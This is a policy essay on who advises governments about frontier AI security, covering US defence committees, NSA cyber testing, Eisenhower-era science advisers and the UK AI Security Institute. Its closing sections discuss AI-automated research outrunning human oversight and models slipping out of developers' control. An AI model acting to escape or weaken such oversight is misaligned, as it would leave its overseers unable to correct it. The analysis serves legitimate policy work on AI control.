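# How governments organise national security advice on frontier AI: military chiefs, civilian advisers and joint councils

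## What governments must decide about frontier AI, and who can advise them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Private companies develop nearly all of these models. When a company tells a government that its newest one has crossed a dangerous threshold, the head of government has to decide what to do and needs advice: what the model can do, what that means for the country's security, and which courses are open. Governments have not settled who should give this advice. Generals, scientists, ministers, intelligence officials and legislators all have some claim to, and they know different things and want different things. (The advice in question is advice about AI, not advice that AI systems produce.)

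The United States faced this problem in August 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was preparing a model called Astra and could not rule out from its own tests that the model had "critical" cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses this term for a model that can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and committed to asking government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had "informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of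 its new Astra AI*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced a broad release in which only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since confirmed that the administration reviewed Astra before its release, in a voluntary process. But as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* pointed out, the White House had not published the framework for such reviews, so outsiders could not tell how officials conducted this one or who advised the president on the result. This was also an easy case, because OpenAI itself wanted to go slowly. The government would face a harder choice if a company wanted to release a model against the advice of government testers.

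American documents from 2026 use the name Department of War for the Department of Defense. Since 29 September 2026, federal agencies have also had to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI. The change therefore does not mark a technical milestone, and the term does not refer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, a hypothetical machine superior to people in every domain.

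### The decisions that need advice

A warning like OpenAI's can lead to several quite different requests for advice. Seven decisions cover most of them.

- Release of a model: may the developer offer it to everyone, only to selected customers, or to nobody yet?
- A halt to training: should the government ask or order a developer to stop building a more capable model?
- Military use: which tasks may the armed forces and intelligence agencies give to the model, and who answers for the outcome?
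- Access for allies: which foreign governments and companies may use it?
- Response to an incident: when a model does damage or slips out of its developer's control, who finds the cause, and what has to be shut down?
- A state-run project: should the government build and run frontier systems itself?
- An agreement with a rival: what limits would both sides accept, and could either check that the other keeps them?

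Governments have much more power over some of these decisions than over others. An American president cannot at present forbid a release under the order that governs reviews like Astra's, because the order expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence. There is a similar gap in the authority to order a halt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called that month for government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk, which would close part of the gap. Companies can stop on their own, but in February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scaled back its pledge to do so. It argued that if one careful developer halts while its rivals carry on, the result may be less safe. If that argument is right, an effective halt has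 to come from someone with authority over all the developers, so a government would have to decide whether to order one.

Washington has already begun to act on military use and on allies. In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is meant to "accelerate AI adoption" in the armed forces and intelligence agencies while keeping their systems controllable. It also orders a review of the Department of War's rules on autonomy in weapons, as reported in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. The survey also records that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. Until then such controls had mostly applied to chips and the machines that make them.

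The nearest thing to a state-run project is the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme of AI for science, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, go further in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility where the government would run large numbers of AI agents to learn what threats an adversary could create with them. They argue that no theory predicts what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer might discover, so a state cannot know without trying it. The paper also favours agreements between states, including norms on whether a country may attack another's AI infrastructure and possible treaties on military uses of AI.

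No profession is expert in all seven. Decisions about releasing a model with strong cyber skills depend first on measuring what it can do, whereas decisions about a treaty depend on intelligence about the other side and on whether inspectors could detect cheating. The expertise needed also changes with the technology. Horizon observed that the US Treasury had very little to do with AI policy until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears for the banks' software and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became one of the most active voices in the field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a similar shock in biology. Others doubt it, but if he is right, different offices will have to supply the advice.

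### Testing, advising, coordinating and deciding

A government's response to a company's warning involves four jobs. A technical evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, tests the model and reports what it can do. An adviser weighs the test results against the government's other concerns and recommends a course of action. A coordinating body assigns work to departments and checks that they do it. A decision-maker chooses what to do and is accountable for that choice.

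A body's name is a poor guide to which of these jobs it does. The US Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced in November 2026, mainly coordinates prosecutors in different offices so that they don't interfere with one another's AI cases. But its members also recommend enforcement priorities and advise on legislation, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

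In that case the mixture probably does little harm. The arrangements for testing frontier models are more serious. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Department of War acts through the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), its agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The Director then determines which models have reached the threshold. Developers who choose to take part can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

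The Director, General Joshua Rudd, therefore helps to write the test, helps to set the pass mark and announces the results. He also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace. A commander of cyber forces may want to keep the software flaws that a new model finds for his own use, while a hospital that runs the software wants them fixed at once. There is no evidence that Rudd has let one post influence the other, but because the test is classified, an outsider would struggle to find out if he had.

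OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models, and CAISI already has voluntary agreements with the main developers. Under the order, however, CAISI's parent agency has only a right to be consulted. There is also a decent case for the NSA's role, since it has some of the best cyber specialists in the government and Rudd must consult several civilian officials before he designates a model. The designation also cannot block a release, which limits the damage if it is biased or mistaken. If Congress made release depend on the designation, that protection would disappear, and a single general would help to design the test, judge the product and, in practice, control whether it could go on sale.

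### How to compare advisory bodies

Six features of a security advisory body matter most: who sits on it, who chairs it, whom it reports to, whether it has a secretariat, what classified and company information its members see, and whether they have a right of dissent.

An advisory body's members determine which knowledge and interests inform its advice. Military chiefs are a state's senior serving officers, such as the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They know what forces can do with a weapon and will usually have to fight with it or against it. A civilian adviser is a scientist, official or outside expert who advises the government and holds no military command. Civilians have interests too. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for example, includes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who knows the industry better than most officials can and whose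 company earns its money from the growth of AI.

The chair of an advisory body usually controls the discussion and sums it up for the person who decides. If the body reports to a minister, its advice reaches the head of government only when that minister passes it on. A secretariat is the permanent staff that sets a council's agenda, keeps its records and follows up its decisions. Without one, that work falls to whichever department has staff to spare, and in most governments the defence department has more spare staff than the science adviser does.

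The other features may not matter if an adviser lacks access to information. An adviser without a security clearance cannot see the threshold that defines a covered frontier model. An adviser with clearance but no access to the developer's data may see a score but be unable to tell how the testers obtained it. The American order makes the government's access to covered models subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, so even some government advisers will probably see less than others.

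A right of dissent lets an adviser put a disagreement before the decision-maker on the record. Without it, a committee can settle its differences in private and send up a single agreed paper, and a president may never learn that the only member who had examined the model objected.

### Five views and where they part

Five views on who should advise compete with one another, and each has older precedents than AI.

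Some people think the defence department and the military chiefs should lead, particularly the principal military adviser, the officer whom law or custom names as the government's first source of military advice (in the United States, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs). Others would have civilian scientists advise the head of government directly, because they understand the technology and have no forces to equip with it. A third group favours a political-military council, a standing body with a permanent staff in which ministers and military chiefs meet to prepare or take decisions on security. For AI, the council would also include scientists, and it is a useful comparison for the UK's AI Cabinet Committee. Those who put speed and secrecy first prefer a small group around the head of government. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump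 announced a group of this kind, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. Others would seek advice outside the executive, from commissions and legislative committees, because their members do not owe their posts to the person they advise.

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact, and history has something to offer on each.

People on all sides of the argument over who sits on the council tend to assume that soldiers and civilians give different advice about new weapons. Some expect officers to be more eager to use a new weapon, and others expect them to be more aware of what can go wrong with it. If the two groups mostly agree, or if they split along other lines, such as between those who would own the weapon and those who would not, the argument matters much less.

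People also disagree about how standing councils affect decisions. Supporters expect regular meetings and a good staff to bring out objections early. Critics fear that once military chiefs have a permanent seat, ministers will hesitate to act without their consent, which would in effect give the chiefs a veto.

National security advice on frontier AI also depends on technical assessment. Ministers and generals cannot test a model themselves, so they rely on an intelligence agency, a civilian institute or the company that built it. A well-designed council that hears only the developer's account of its own product may give worse advice than a badly designed one with an independent evaluator.

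The fourth question is whether advice can arrive in time. Defence ministries plan over decades. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Generous and colleagues gave an example of how badly such planning can go wrong when AI enters a field. In competitions to predict protein shapes by computer, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. An analyst who extended that trend would have expected near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached it within a few years.

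The 30 days of access in the American order are very short by comparison, and a committee that meets quarterly could have no meeting in that time. Generous and colleagues hoped that the interval between a powerful model's creation and its spread to everyone else might be long enough to warn decision-makers, though they admitted that laboratories like their own had so far not been effective at giving such warnings.

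## The case for advice led by the defence department and the military chiefs

People who want the defence department to lead usually start from who suffers the consequences of bad advice. If a government misjudges a frontier model and a rival uses a similar one to shut down the country's ports, the armed forces have to deal with the result, and some of their people may die. A scientist who gave the same advice would lose some reputation. On this view, the armed forces should therefore lead the advice.

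The American defence department also has practical advantages. Because it contains the NSA, its staff can consider the results of the classified cyber test, American war plans and intelligence on Chinese developers together, without security clearances for a new group of outsiders. Its officers are also used to planning for events that will probably never happen. The department has kept plans for nuclear war for decades, so it should find it easier than the Commerce Department does to take seriously the possibility that a model slips out of control.

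The armed forces will also probably be the heaviest state users of frontier AI. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the US defence department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier models, had over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 AI agents in use. In September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he said that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before it arrived. Stanley credited the department's data platform and Maven, a system that brings intelligence and targeting data together on one screen, with enabling American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran. He argued that no company can match the department's operational data or its chances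 to test systems in live conditions.

These are the department's own figures, and the number of users is weak evidence of how well anyone understands the models' failures. Still, an adviser who has seen AI tools work and fail in a real war knows something that a laboratory cannot learn from a benchmark. That experience is a good reason to listen to the department on military use, but a weaker reason to let it lead on whether a company may sell a model to hospitals and banks.

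### How military advice reaches the president

American law already gives military officers a formal way to advise the president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used to advise as a group, and each chief could delay a paper that hurt his own service, so presidents often received advice with little substance. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 made the Chairman alone the principal military adviser to the President, the National Security Council and the Secretary of Defense. The Chairman commands no forces. Orders go from the President through the Secretary to the commanders in the field, so the officer who advises on an operation does not also run it.

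Section 151 of title 10 of the US Code is meant to stop a single adviser from withholding his colleagues' views. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must inform the president of the range of military opinion on a question, though only as the Chairman considers appropriate. But if another member of the Joint Chiefs gives him a disagreement, he must present it at the same time as his own advice. The president can also ask any of the chiefs directly for an opinion, and a chief may take a recommendation to Congress after informing the Secretary of Defense.

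Suppose the Chairman favoured using an AI agent in missile warning, and the Chief of Space Operations thought that an enemy could feed it false data. If the Chief submitted that objection, the president would receive both opinions together. Few bodies that advise on AI have such a strong right of dissent. But only the eight members of the Joint Chiefs can use it, so an NSA engineer who had tested the agent and found the weakness would have to persuade one of them to submit the objection.

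The Chairman's job is also to give *military* advice. That plainly covers weapons, and probably a foreign attack on an American data centre. It is much less clear whether military advice covers the commercial release of a model with strong cyber capabilities.

### Huntington, Cohen and what officers know

The classic defence of a separate sphere for officers is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He argued that officers form a profession, as doctors do, with expertise in organising and directing force. Civilians can control that profession by drawing it into their own politics, which he called subjective control, or by letting it run its own affairs and expecting political neutrality in return, which he called objective control. He preferred objective control because he thought it kept an army obedient and good at its job.

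In Huntington's scheme, an officer tells the government what its security requires and explains the military implications of each option. He then carries out the government's decision, even if he thinks it is wrong. Huntington also believed that the profession makes people cautious. An officer who will have to answer for a defeat tends to rate threats high, ask for more forces than he has and dislike military adventures. If that is right, military chiefs should be good at telling a president how an AI system could fail.

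Eliot Cohen replied in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders. All four examined the details of plans, sought other opinions and replaced generals whose answers did not satisfy them, rather than leaving war to the professionals. Cohen called this an unequal dialogue, in which both sides speak bluntly and often but the civilian decides. His deeper objection was that military judgement is less settled than medical judgement. Officers disagree among themselves about basic matters, few have fought a war like the one they face, and a choice that looks technical may settle a political question.

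On frontier AI, Cohen's position looks stronger. Huntington's argument depends on officers knowing something that civilians don't, and they do know what happens when a targeting system fails in the field. But private companies build the models, and no general has spent a career commanding AI agents. An officer who forecasts what next year's models will do is mostly repeating someone else's estimate, so a president should ask where it came from.

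Another weakness in the case for military advice is that it relies on the caution of professional officers, while political appointees who favour speed now set the tone of the American department's AI policy. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Stanley to his post in January 2026, he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" (quoted in the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The barriers he meant to remove included obstacles in testing and evaluation. His AI strategy of the same month ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their operators intend (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). In September Stanley rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

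Hegseth and Stanley may be right about the race with China, but the department has put less effort into watching for things that could go wrong. By February 2026, the office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) takes that count from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Soldiers' habit of planning for the worst is a reason to favour military-led advice only if soldiers are the ones giving it.

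### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, tried to make the department plan further ahead. He introduced a bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon by 1 April 2026. The bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

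Rounds made the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chairs. The other officers were the deputies to the heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. The other civilians were the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. That makes seven officers and six civilians, and the Secretary may add people from elsewhere in the department and from its innovation centres. The under secretary for policy, whose office works on defence strategy, has no guaranteed seat, and neither does anyone from the White House, the Commerce Department or a university.

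The idea then moved into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. A committee-stage version, section 1626, still used the AGI name, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. The compromise text that House and Senate negotiators later published called the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) became law on 18 December 2025.

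Section 1535 kept Rounds's co-chairs, members and deadlines but widened the committee's work. Its duties are to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach AGI;
- forecast, over several time horizons, how models, agents, chips and infrastructure could lead to AGI;
- assess where adversaries are heading, including any attempt to build AGI;
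- analyse what advanced AI in military networks would do to the work of commanders;
- draw up a strategy for adopting such systems, with limits that keep people in decisions and let them override the machine;
- find ways to defend against an enemy that uses advanced AI.

Congress added the policy for future systems and the study of commanders. It also added the attention to human override, as Rounds's bill had asked only for "ethical and policy guardrails". In exchange, it dropped his suggestions for financing AGI through purchase commitments and loan guarantees, along with his definition of AGI, although the final text still uses the term. Leaving the term undefined spares the committee a long argument about whether a given model qualifies, and makes it harder for Congress to complain later that the committee avoided the subject.

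The committee must meet at least once every three months, which Rounds's bill did not require. The Deputy Secretary has to report its findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, and the committee expires at the end of that year. Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and noted that Congress gave it no staff or budget. Its members run large organisations, so they may hand the work to subordinates, who could write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. Section 1535 contains no right of dissent and does not require the Deputy Secretary to tell Congress if the Vice Chairman disagrees with the report.

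A committee of this kind can still be useful. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the department has used similar committees to push through work on software and autonomous systems. Advanced AI competes for attention inside the Pentagon with ships, missiles and pay, and regular meetings with the Deputy Secretary may be the only way to get it onto the agenda.

### Whether the committee exists

The deadline for forming the committee was 1 April 2026, and there is no public evidence that the department met it. In early March Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" in a story about a letter from Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who asked Hegseth for a staff-level briefing on the plans within 60 days. Stanley's written statement to Congress in mid-May covered swarming drones, data centres and AI agents but did not mention the committee,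 although the law gives his post a seat on it. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee had been set up or had met, and nothing published since appears to settle the question.

The committee may exist anyway, because the law does not require the department to announce it. Its members are publicly identified only by post. When section 1535 became law, Steve Feinberg was Deputy Secretary and General Christopher Mahoney was Vice Chairman, which made them the designated co-chairs. The department has not said whether the committee meets or who attends.

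Information about one of the seats has become harder to find. In November 2026 the department renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, to comply with Trump's order on terminology. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website named only two officials, Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, the system that helps to choose targets. An anonymous source told her that the programme's director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left and that several other senior jobs were empty. A reorganisation could explain much of this, and the new name does not change Stanley's legal duties. But if Congress cannot find out who runs Maven, it will struggle to judge the advice that comes from the same office.

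### The missing intelligence chair

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an independent body created by Congress, had recommended a broader steering committee on emerging technology with three chairs: the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence. The third chair would have brought in the intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, so that people who follow foreign technology would sit with those who buy weapons and plan for war.

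Congress had by then enacted a narrower version. Section 236 of the defence act for 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, allowed but did not require the Secretary of Defense to create a committee on emerging technology. All the members it named came from his own department. Section 1535 required him to create a committee and focused it on advanced AI but, like section 236, left out the intelligence chair.

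The questions in Senator Jim Banks's letter, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), show why that matters. Banks wanted the committee to estimate the gap between American and Chinese models and work out whether China could train a model in a hidden data centre. He also asked whether AI that improves AI research could give one side a lasting lead. He accepted that several of these questions would need help from the intelligence agencies, and suggested that the committee set requirements for what the agencies collect. The under secretary for intelligence can pass such requests on, but a co-chair from the agencies could have committed people to answering them.

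### What the 2027 defence bill would add

The defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year may change some of this, if it passes. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House approved its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, eight days after the Senate failed to start debate on its own. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers.

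Published summaries of the House and Senate versions describe no change to the steering committee. The House version would create a department-wide programme to record and fix AI incidents, which would give the department's advisers better evidence about failures. The House committee also backed a framework for getting new models into use faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. On autonomous weapons, Basumallik and colleagues found that the House text would require procedures to identify the human commander responsible for each use of force, and that the Senate text would regulate the subject in much more detail.

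Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina made a more ambitious proposal. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give Stanley's office a permanent AGI Preparedness Initiative to run war games on AI crises, write response plans and examine whether the department should build AGI itself in a secure facility. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need graduate training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and some would spend 90 days or more at AI companies. This would provide much of the expertise that section 1535 did not fund. However, MeriTalk's account of the bill that passed the House does not mention the amendment, so it may not have been adopted.

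### Advice that stops at the Secretary

Even a well-run steering committee would have limited reach. It belongs to the Secretary of Defense, and its one required report goes to Congress. The president, who would have to decide on a treaty with China or a request to halt training, receives its advice only if the Secretary or the Chairman takes it to him. In October 2026, Trump gave the White House AI portfolio to someone outside the department, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton's office has no seat on the committee under section 1535, although the 2021 design would have made his deputy one of its three chairs.

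Defenders of the Pentagon's role can fairly argue that its advice already has ways to reach the president. The Secretary is a member of the National Security Council, and the Chairman advises it by law. The Vice Chairman, who helps to chair the committee, is also one of the Joint Chiefs. If he submitted a disagreement with the Chairman's advice, the Chairman would have to present both views to the president. Harrigan's amendment would go further by having the department's AI chief make policy recommendations directly to the president.

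The committee's findings could therefore reach the White House, but each existing route depends on a busy person choosing to use it. That may be good enough for decisions about the armed forces' own AI, where the Secretary has most of the authority. But when the decision is about releasing a commercial model, the president hears from the Pentagon late, or only through Clayton.

### Chiefs who can lose their jobs

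The other serious worry is whether military chiefs will give candid advice. On 21 February 2025 Trump dismissed the Chairman, General Charles Q. Brown, less than halfway through a four-year term, and gave no reason in his announcement. Hegseth said the same evening that he was also replacing the head of the Navy, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, and the Vice Chief of Staff of the Air Force, General James Slife. Section 1535 later put the holder of Slife's post on the AI committee. Trump chose Dan Caine, a retired lieutenant general, to succeed Brown. Caine had held none of the senior posts that the law normally requires of a Chairman, though the president can waive that rule.

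Five former defence secretaries, including Jim Mattis, who had served under Trump, asked Congress to hold hearings on the dismissals. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists firings that some lawmakers see as politically motivated among the causes of friction between Congress and the Pentagon. The fear is that an officer who has seen colleagues dismissed without explanation will hesitate to tell the president that a favoured AI programme is unsafe.

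Hegseth replied that a president deserves to pick his own military advisers and that earlier presidents had removed generals too. The president does have that power, since the Chairman serves at his pleasure, and a president who distrusts his Chairman will probably ignore him even if the post is secure. But the best-known precedent is not very close, since Harry Truman removed Douglas MacArthur in 1951 after the general publicly challenged Truman's Korea policy.

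A better reply is that civilian advisers are no safer. A president can dismiss his science adviser just as easily, and no law requires anyone to pass on the adviser's dissent. The Joint Chiefs therefore have more legal protection than most of the people who might replace them as advisers on AI. It is hard to establish whether they still use it, because their advice is secret and an objection that an officer keeps to himself leaves no record. The service vice chiefs on the AI committee have less protection because they are not members of the Joint Chiefs and so have no right to put a disagreement before the president. They can also lose their posts, as Slife did.

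## The case for civilian scientists who advise the head of government directly

To advise a president on whether a model like Astra is safe to release, someone has to know how the testers ran it, whether more skilled testers would have got more out of it, and whether a low score means that the model lacks a skill or only that nobody found the right way to ask. Generals have to get those answers from somebody else, and supporters of civilian advice want the people who can work them out to speak to the head of government directly, because officials tend to drop the doubts from a technical judgement as they pass it on.

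Many of the dangers also have little to do with war. If a model helped an amateur make a pathogen, hospitals would need advice before armies did. A model that could design its own successors would affect every department, but a defence ministry would tend to see it mainly as something a rival might get first.

A service chief who advises on a new weapon often has a budget that will grow or shrink with the answer, whereas a physicist on leave from a university returns to teaching either way. Dwight Eisenhower, a career army officer, distrusted the services' requests for new weapons. As president, he built a system of advice around scientists who had no such requests to make.

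### The Killian panel

In March 1954 Eisenhower told a group of scientists that he feared a surprise Soviet nuclear attack, and asked whether technology could reduce the danger. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recruited about 40 scientists and engineers to find out. They divided the problem into American striking power, the defence of North America and intelligence. They started work in September and reported in February 1955.

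The panel's members could see secret programmes and question the officers who ran them, but they reported to the White House. The U-2 spy plane shows why this independence mattered. Lockheed had offered the Air Force a light aircraft that could fly above Soviet defences, but the Air Force chose other designs. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, led the panel's intelligence work. He heard about the rejected plane and pressed the Central Intelligence Agency to take it on. In November 1954 he and Killian put the idea to Eisenhower, who approved it before the panel had finished its report. From 1956 the U-2's photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than the Air Force had claimed.

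Killian's panel also urged the president to speed up work on long-range missiles, and in September 1955 he made the intercontinental missile a top national priority. The panel had no programme of its own to protect, but its members were not as detached as the theory requires, since MIT was one of the largest academic recipients of defence money.

### A science committee in the White House

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. A month later Eisenhower made Killian his full-time science adviser and moved an existing group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. It had fewer than 20 members, most of them university scientists who served part-time, and it set up panels of outside experts to study particular problems. Killian attended meetings of the National Security Council and could see the president when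 he needed to.

This access ended some monopolies on advice to the president. Until then Eisenhower had heard about nuclear testing mostly from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and from physicists who agreed with Strauss that the United States should keep testing. In April 1958 the committee told Eisenhower that a halt to testing would favour the United States. He then proposed that Western and Soviet experts study together how to detect violations, and the negotiations that followed led to a 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests. The committee also recommended that a civilian agency run the space programme, which helped lead to the creation of NASA. Under John F. Kennedy it examined pesticides and supported much of what Rachel Carson had written about their dangers.

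The historian Zuoyue Wang argued in *In Sputnik's Shadow* (2008) that the committee was most useful for its scepticism, because its members could tell a president what a technology would not do. Departments and contractors seldom volunteer that information. Killian wrote in his memoirs that Eisenhower, near the end of his life, called the scientists one of the few groups in Washington that seemed to want to help the country rather than themselves.

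### Disagreement in public

Later presidents found the committee's scepticism harder to accept. It had long opposed deploying missile defences, since an attacker could confuse the radars with cheap decoys. In January 1967 Lyndon Johnson consulted the Joint Chiefs and the past and present presidential science advisers. The Chiefs wanted to deploy a system, but the advisers told him that it would not stop a Soviet attack. Two years later Richard Nixon proposed a system called Safeguard. Several former White House advisers testified against it in the Senate, where it survived by a single vote.

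The dispute over a supersonic airliner went further because a serving member took part. In 1969 Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, led a review for the White House that recommended ending government funding for the plane. Nixon's staff kept the review secret and continued to support the project. In 1970 Garwin gave Congress his opinion of the plane as a private witness. Congress ended the funding the next year.

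Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, along with the White House science office. His staff had come to see the scientists as a lobby for his opponents, and opposition to the Vietnam War in the universities had deepened the distrust. Nixon had a reasonable complaint, since a president can hardly speak freely with advisers who may testify against him. But Garwin also had a reasonable complaint, because if the public hears only from advisers who agree with the president, Congress may fund a project without learning that the president's own experts advised against it.

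The law gives members of the Joint Chiefs the right to take recommendations to Congress. Members of the science committee had no such protection, because the committee existed at the president's discretion. Congress created a new White House science office by law in 1976, but presidents can still ignore its advice. On the present President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, company heads hold places that university scientists would once have filled.

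### The AI Security Institute's letter

Britain has come closest to reviving this kind of advice for AI. On 29 November 2026 the directors of AISI, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the prime minister about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds the next, with no people involved (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They concluded that unless something changes, AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The directors said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain".

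They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* reports that no known method can fully ensure that a model acts as its developers intend. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports a further warning that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun.

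According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the directors thought that using AI to build new models could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, and that trouble could start well before AI can do this work without people. If AI agents write code and run experiments faster than a company's staff can check the work, the company will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems, and a fault that those systems miss can pass into the next generation of models. Outsiders may not notice, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them and may never release some.

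AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. Inc. Russia listed these figures on automated research:

- At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- More than 90% of Anthropic's research work involved substantial use of AI, but the company had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.
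- At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September, OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares, if the company had paid its own public prices for them.

These figures are good evidence that AI companies now rely heavily on their own models. They are weaker evidence that progress will exceed people's ability to control it, because they mostly measure how much work the agents do, and a company can double its agents' hours without doubling its discoveries. The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments, and that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power or training data, or by the models' poor grasp of ambiguous results.

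AISI's own measurements are easier to trust, although they cover a narrower subject. AISI had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and stronger models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These findings support the claim that capabilities are growing quickly, but they don't show how well people will be able to control the resulting systems, which nobody has a good way to measure.

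### What Burnham did with it

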